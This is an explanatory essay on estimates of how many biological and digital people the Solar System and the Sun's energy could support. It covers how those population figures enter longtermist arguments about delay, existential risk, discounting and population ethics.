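A digital person would need no farmland, air or room to walk around in. Newberry assumes that 1% of the Sun's output would be available to run digital minds, at 20 watts each. The result is 1.9 × 10^23 minds, which the report rounds to 10^23. (For Earth alone, it also states 20 watts per mind but then divides by 12, which gives 140 trillion digital persons instead of 85 trillion. The Solar System figure does use 20.)

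The other well-known estimate starts from computing speed. In *Matrioshka Brains*, written around 2000, the technologist Robert Bradbury proposed surrounding the Sun with nested layers of computers, each running on the heat from the layer inside it. He estimated that they could perform 10^42 operations per second. If a human brain performs 10^17 operations per second, that is enough for 10^25 minds. Bostrom uses this figure in his "astronomical waste" argument.

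The two estimates differ almost entirely because Bradbury's uses all of the Sun's light and Newberry's uses 1%. Each of Bradbury's 10^25 minds gets 38 watts, about twice Newberry's allotment. Both estimates depend on computers becoming about as energy-efficient as brains.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts. If a brain needs 10^17 operations per second, running one mind would take about 100 H100s and 70 kilowatts. The Sun could then power 5 × 10^21 minds, only slightly more than the number of biological people it could support at 100 kilowatts each. Bradbury's figure requires chips nearly 2,000 times as efficient as the H100. This seems physically possible, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature is about 1/130,000 of the energy he allows for each operation.

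The computing power needed to match a brain is even less certain. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, and unlikely that it would take more than 10^21. With Bradbury's computers, those figures give 10^27 and 10^21 minds. His estimates are for performing tasks as well as a brain does. Copying a particular person's brain in enough detail to preserve their memories and character could take much more.

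The supply of material also limits the number of minds. If each mind ran on a computer weighing 1.4 kilograms, about as much as a human brain, the computers for 10^25 minds would weigh more than the four rocky planets together. Computers for Newberry's 1.9 × 10^23 minds would take most of Mercury's mass. The asteroid belt could supply computers for only 1.7 × 10^21 minds, even if none of its material went to collectors or cooling equipment.

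The 20 watts allotted to each digital person power only thinking, and a biological brain also runs on 20 watts. Newberry's estimate for biological people instead allots 16 megawatts per person, which counts all the sunlight that falls on Earth. If digital persons used 10 kilowatts each, to allow for industry, data storage and elaborate virtual surroundings, 1% of the Sun's output would support 3.8 × 10^20 of them.

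All of these figures apply only if the minds would count morally as people. Newberry supports the prospect of digital persons with surveys of AI researchers, including one from 2016 in which respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2061. AI has since advanced much faster than most experts expected. But a machine can be very capable without being conscious, and Newberry accepts that such systems need not be people in the moral sense. If consciousness requires a living brain, the number of digital persons the Sun could support is zero.

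A digital mind running at a tenth of normal speed would need about a tenth of the power, so the same sunlight could support ten times as many minds at once, each experiencing a tenth as much per year. A digital civilisation could therefore raise its population by slowing everybody down, without adding to the total amount of experience. The number of digital persons alive at once means little unless their speed is also given. The figures of 10^23 and 10^25 both assume minds that run about as fast as ours.

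## Using the figure to value the future

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delay in settling space loses an enormous amount of value, because sunlight that goes unused can't be recovered and its energy could have supported worthwhile lives. He also argued that a utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise total well-being, should still care far more about whether humanity survives than about how soon it expands. The number of people a star can support determines how much value a delay loses, but it does not affect Bostrom's comparison of speed with survival.

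### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10^13 stars. He assumes each star has Bradbury's computers, which could run 10^25 simulated minds per star, or 10^38 in total. If each mind that runs for a century counts as one life, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 3 × 10^28 per second, which he rounds up to 10^29.

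He also gives a figure for readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible. With 10^10 biological people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 lives.

Ten billion people is only a little more than Earth's population today. O'Neill's roomy habitats would house 5,700 times as many using just the asteroid belt, and Newberry's estimate, based on sunlight, is two billion times as large. Bostrom deliberately chose a low number because he only wanted to show that the loss is huge. The same figure of ten billion per star appears in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill.

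The same calculation works for the Solar System alone. Each second of delay would mean about 18,000 fewer lives with O'Neill's population of 57 trillion, which leaves people plenty of room, and about six billion fewer with Newberry's 2 × 10^19.

These losses matter morally only on certain assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, and that a life doesn't count for less when many other people are also happy or when it comes later. He thinks the conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were relaxed somewhat, but discounting future lives at a steady rate would weaken it greatly. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/20,000 of a life today.

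### Why safety beats speed

Delay is not the only way to lose future lives. Humanity might never settle space at all, because of extinction or some other existential catastrophe that permanently ruins its prospects. Suppose that settled space would support V lives per year and would remain usable for T years. Raising the chance of getting there by Δp gains Δp × V × T lives on average. A delay of D years costs V × D lives. The two are equal when

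D = Δp × T

V appears on both sides and cancels, so it makes no difference whether each star supports ten billion people or 10^25. If T is a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions. For the Solar System alone, with five billion years of sunlight left, one percentage point is worth a delay of 50 million years.

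The formula slightly understates the case for safety, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival is only 50%, an extra percentage point of survival is worth nearly twice as long a delay as the formula gives.

A researcher choosing between faster and safer space settlement can therefore ignore the tonnes and watts in the previous two sections. The population does matter to someone choosing between protecting future lives and helping people now. Malaria nets save the same number of people today however many could live around the Sun, so V doesn't cancel in that comparison.

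### From people to total lives

Comparing future lives with present ones requires an estimate of total lives. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives several. The lowest, 10^35 biological lives, assumes about 10^20 reachable stars, a habitable planet around one in ten of them, and a billion people on each planet for a billion years. Newberry considers this extremely conservative, since a billion is less than almost any estimate of how many people Earth can support.

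Replacing the planets with O'Neill habitats raises the book's total 100-million-fold, to about 10^43. If people lived in habitats around all 10^20 stars for the same billion years, that total would mean about ten quadrillion people per star. This matches Lewis's figure for the Solar System and is about twice what O'Neill's most crowded habitats could house using the asteroid belt. The book doesn't show this calculation, so the agreement may be accidental.

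With digital persons the total becomes 10^58, but this assumes computers that use almost the minimum possible energy per operation. They would be about 100,000 times as efficient as Bradbury's.

Newberry's total for the Solar System starts with how long people could live there. The lower bound is one million years, the estimate for humanity on Earth, and the upper bound is the Sun's remaining five billion. Treating every duration in between as equally likely gives an average of 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries. The total is then

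2 × 10^19 lives per century × 2.5 × 10^7 centuries = 5 × 10^26 lives

which Newberry rounds to 10^27. This assumes that people fill the Solar System early, although on this timescale a few hundred thousand years would still count as early.

The same conversion gives much smaller totals for the estimates based on asteroid material.

| Estimate | People alive at once | Duration | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
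| Newberry, sunlight | 2 × 10^19 | 2.5 billion years | 5 × 10^26 |
| O'Neill, low density | 5.7 × 10^13 | 2.5 billion years | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Mautner, sustained population | 1.2 × 10^12 | 5 billion years | 6 × 10^19 |
| Mautner, with the measured belt mass | 2.9 × 10^11 | 5 billion years | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Newberry, Earth only | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1 million years | 1.1 × 10^14 |

Mautner's total does not depend on how quickly settlers use the asteroids. If 0.01% of living matter is lost for good each year, a kilogram lasts 10,000 years on average. The asteroids can therefore supply a fixed number of kilogram-years, whether a huge population uses them up early or a small one makes them last. A delay of a million years would not reduce the number of lives, as long as enough time remained to use the material. Bostrom's argument about waste is much stronger for sunlight, which nobody can save for later.

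Newberry also calculates a total for an "extremely conservative reader" who gives the Solar System scenario a chance of one in 10,000, and settlement of other stars no chance at all. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital persons, who use resources a billion times as efficiently as biological people. The report prints 10^28 expected lives. But its stated inputs give about 10^23:

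10^27 × 10^−4 × (1 + 10^−12 × 10^9) ≈ 10^23

The printed figure can't be right. It is ten times the total for a biological population that is certain to settle the Solar System, and digital persons add only 0.1%. The figure would be right if the digital share were one in 10,000 instead of one in a trillion, so a wrong entry in the table may have caused the error.

### Future lives against present ones

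In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use Newberry's totals to argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Their main estimate is 10^24 expected future lives. They also use two lower estimates so that the case doesn't depend entirely on tiny chances of enormous populations. The low estimate, 10^18, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching Newberry's total for the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10^14, leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

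"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares ways of preventing extinction with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Prevention is the better use of money if the expected number of future lives is greater than 0.025 divided by the reduction in extinction risk that $100 buys.

| Use of money | Reduction in risk per $100 | Future lives needed to match bednets |
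|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10^−19 | 8 × 10^16 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 2 × 10^−16 | about 10^14 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 10^−12 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

The reductions come from Greaves and MacAskill, and the asteroid figure is more reliable than the AI figure. The asteroid figure is based on known impact rates and a survey with a known cost. The AI figure is based on their judgement that a billion dollars would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes, and that such a catastrophe has at least a 0.1% chance of happening this century.

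On these numbers, AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets even if nobody ever leaves Earth, and pandemic prevention is about as cost-effective. The asteroid search matches bednets only if there are more future people than Earth alone is likely to support, so the Solar System's population matters for that comparison.

A one-in-a-billion chance of reaching Newberry's total easily justifies the asteroid search. The same chance of reaching O'Neill's low-density total adds only 1.4 × 10^12 expected lives, about 1% of what Earth alone would contribute. To justify the search, the chance of settlement would have to be at least about one in 17,000 with O'Neill's figure, or one in 700 with Mautner's sustained population. Neither is outlandish, but both are much stronger claims than one in a billion. Even if settlement were certain, both populations would fall short of the main estimate of 10^24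 lives, which requires denser populations, digital persons or other stars.

All of these comparisons also assume that preventing extinction now still makes a difference billions of years later. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examined the worry that it might not. If later events keep pushing civilisation towards or away from survival, the effect of today's efforts gradually fades, making the far future less relevant to present choices. He built one model in which humanity spreads to other stars and one in which it stays on Earth, but neither covers a civilisation that fills the Solar System and goes no further.

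In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) simplifies the interstellar model. Settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star adds 300 million years of healthy life per year, roughly what 300 million people would have. A million dollars can buy either 10,000 years of healthy life now or a tiny increase in the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Spending the money on survival is better if the later risk of extinction stays below about 1.3% per century.

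The population per star only weakly affects that threshold. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so in this version the tolerable yearly risk rises with the fourth root of the population. If each star had three trillion people, 10,000 times as many, the tolerable yearly risk would be ten times higher, or about 13% per century. Three trillion is only a twentieth of O'Neill's roomy population for the asteroid belt.

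In the published version, Tarsney (2023) concluded that prioritising the far future looks right for anyone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views about the world, that result depends on tiny chances of astronomical gains.

### Would people fill the space?

Thorstad objects that these calculations use the maximum possible population when they should use a forecast. Rich societies could already support many more children than they choose to have. If fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, each generation would be roughly a fifth smaller than the last, and the total number of future people would be finite. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that puts this total at 20 to 30 billion. At that size, the Solar System's resources would be irrelevant, and on Greaves and MacAskill's numbers even AI safety would only about match bednets.

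One reply is that groups with high fertility will make up a growing share of the population until growth resumes. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that many children don't adopt their parents' preference for large families. Both points are good evidence about the next century or two, but much weaker evidence about the next million years, in which a single lasting reversal would be enough for growth to resume.

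A better reply is that the average matters here, not the most likely outcome. Even a 0.1% chance that people eventually fill the asteroid belt at O'Neill's low density and stay for 2.5 billion years contributes 1.4 × 10^18 expected lives. That is tens of millions of times the Geruso and Spears projection. Thorstad accepts that the future is uncertain, but points out that doubting the pessimistic projections is very different from expecting people to fill all the available space. He makes an exception for digital minds, which might expand much more readily if somebody programmed them to value expansion.

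In 2026, critics still doubted the basic assumptions that a world would keep a population of eight billion for hundreds of thousands of years and that people could live in space for long. The difficulty of settling space is a good reason to lower the probability that it will happen, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero.

### Would they last?

A civilisation would have to be extraordinarily safe to last Newberry's 2.5 billion years. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. A risk of 20% per century, which is close to some estimates of the risk today, gives four centuries. At that risk, Thorstad's Solar System figure falls from 10^27 lives to 4 × 10^19. The figure is 10^21 at a risk of 1% per century and 10^22 at 0.1%.

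Even the smallest of those totals is still 40 times Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate. But they hold only if the Solar System is full from the start. If filling it took 100,000 years, a civilisation facing a 1% risk per century would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting that long.

Continuing risk also weakens the case for putting safety before speed. The population still cancels out, but T is no longer billions of years. At a steady risk of 0.1% per century, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of about a thousand years instead of ten million.

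*High risk, low reward*, a companion paper, shows that if every century has the same value and the same risk, eliminating all risk in this century is worth only one extra century of life, because survivors face the same danger again in the next. A higher risk makes a rescue more likely to be needed but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Defenders usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. Suppose that risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, the same cut would be worth a tenth of one century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. Settling space could itself reduce some risks because, as Newberry notes, almost all known natural catastrophes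 affect only Earth. It would protect less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which could travel with the settlers.

Nobody knows future risk well enough to choose a single value for r, and this helps the defenders. Someone might think there is a 99% chance that risk will stay at 1% per century and a 1% chance that it will fall almost to zero. The second possibility would contribute about 5 × 10^24 lives, thousands of times as many as the first. Thorstad's objection therefore lowers the total much less for people who are unsure about it than for people who fully accept it. But for those who are unsure, nearly all the value then comes from an unlikely scenario.

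### Does creating people add value?

All the totals so far depend on the assumption that adding a happy person makes the world better. Many philosophers disagree. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. Extinction would then be terrible for its victims, but the people who were never born would not count as a loss.

Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would have taken an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a loss he puts in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. But he adds that if life extension allowed some people alive today to live until space is settled, they could gain enormously. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age would miss the benefits.

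On this version, the relevant figure is the resources available per living person, not the maximum population. Dividing the Sun's output among today's eight billion people would give each about a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. As Bostrom admits, it is doubtful that this would make anyone much happier unless technology provides new ways to turn resources into well-being.

Population size matters less in a moral theory based on average quality of life, as Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) note in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. Under a theory that gives most weight to suffering, population growth could even be bad, if more people meant much more suffering.

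Greaves and MacAskill reply that we could improve the lives of a large future population that will exist anyway, according to *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan, 2022). The population ceiling still matters in this argument, because a small improvement for 2 × 10^19 people is worth far more than the same improvement for 57 trillion. But the argument requires some action today that would predictably make those lives better, which is harder to identify than an asteroid on a collision course.

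### Small chances of huge numbers

Newberry argues that large-scale settlement matters even if it is very unlikely, since a one-in-a-million chance of 10^27 lives still gives 10^21 expected lives, ten million times as many as on Earth alone. Critics call this sort of reasoning fanatical, because enough possible lives can outweigh any probability, however small. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances would use the Earth-only estimate of 10^14 instead.

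It is hard to say where such a cut-off should be. People also pay for seat belts and asteroid searches to avoid something unlikely, and few object to either. The chance of settlement is different because there is no record of past cases to estimate it from, so "one in a million" may mean little more than "very unlikely".

The one-in-a-million probability also has to cover three conditions together. Settlement must be technically possible, people must multiply until they use nearly all the Sun's light, and their civilisation must last for billions of years. A reader who gives one-in-a-million odds to large space settlements alone would have to multiply by the chances of the other two conditions, which could make the result far smaller.

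Finally, the answer depends on Newberry's figure for the population. With O'Neill's roomy habitats, a one-in-a-million chance gives 1.4 × 10^15 expected lives, about 13 times as many as could live on Earth if nobody ever settled space. With Mautner's sustained population, it gives 6 × 10^13, which is fewer than the total for Earth.
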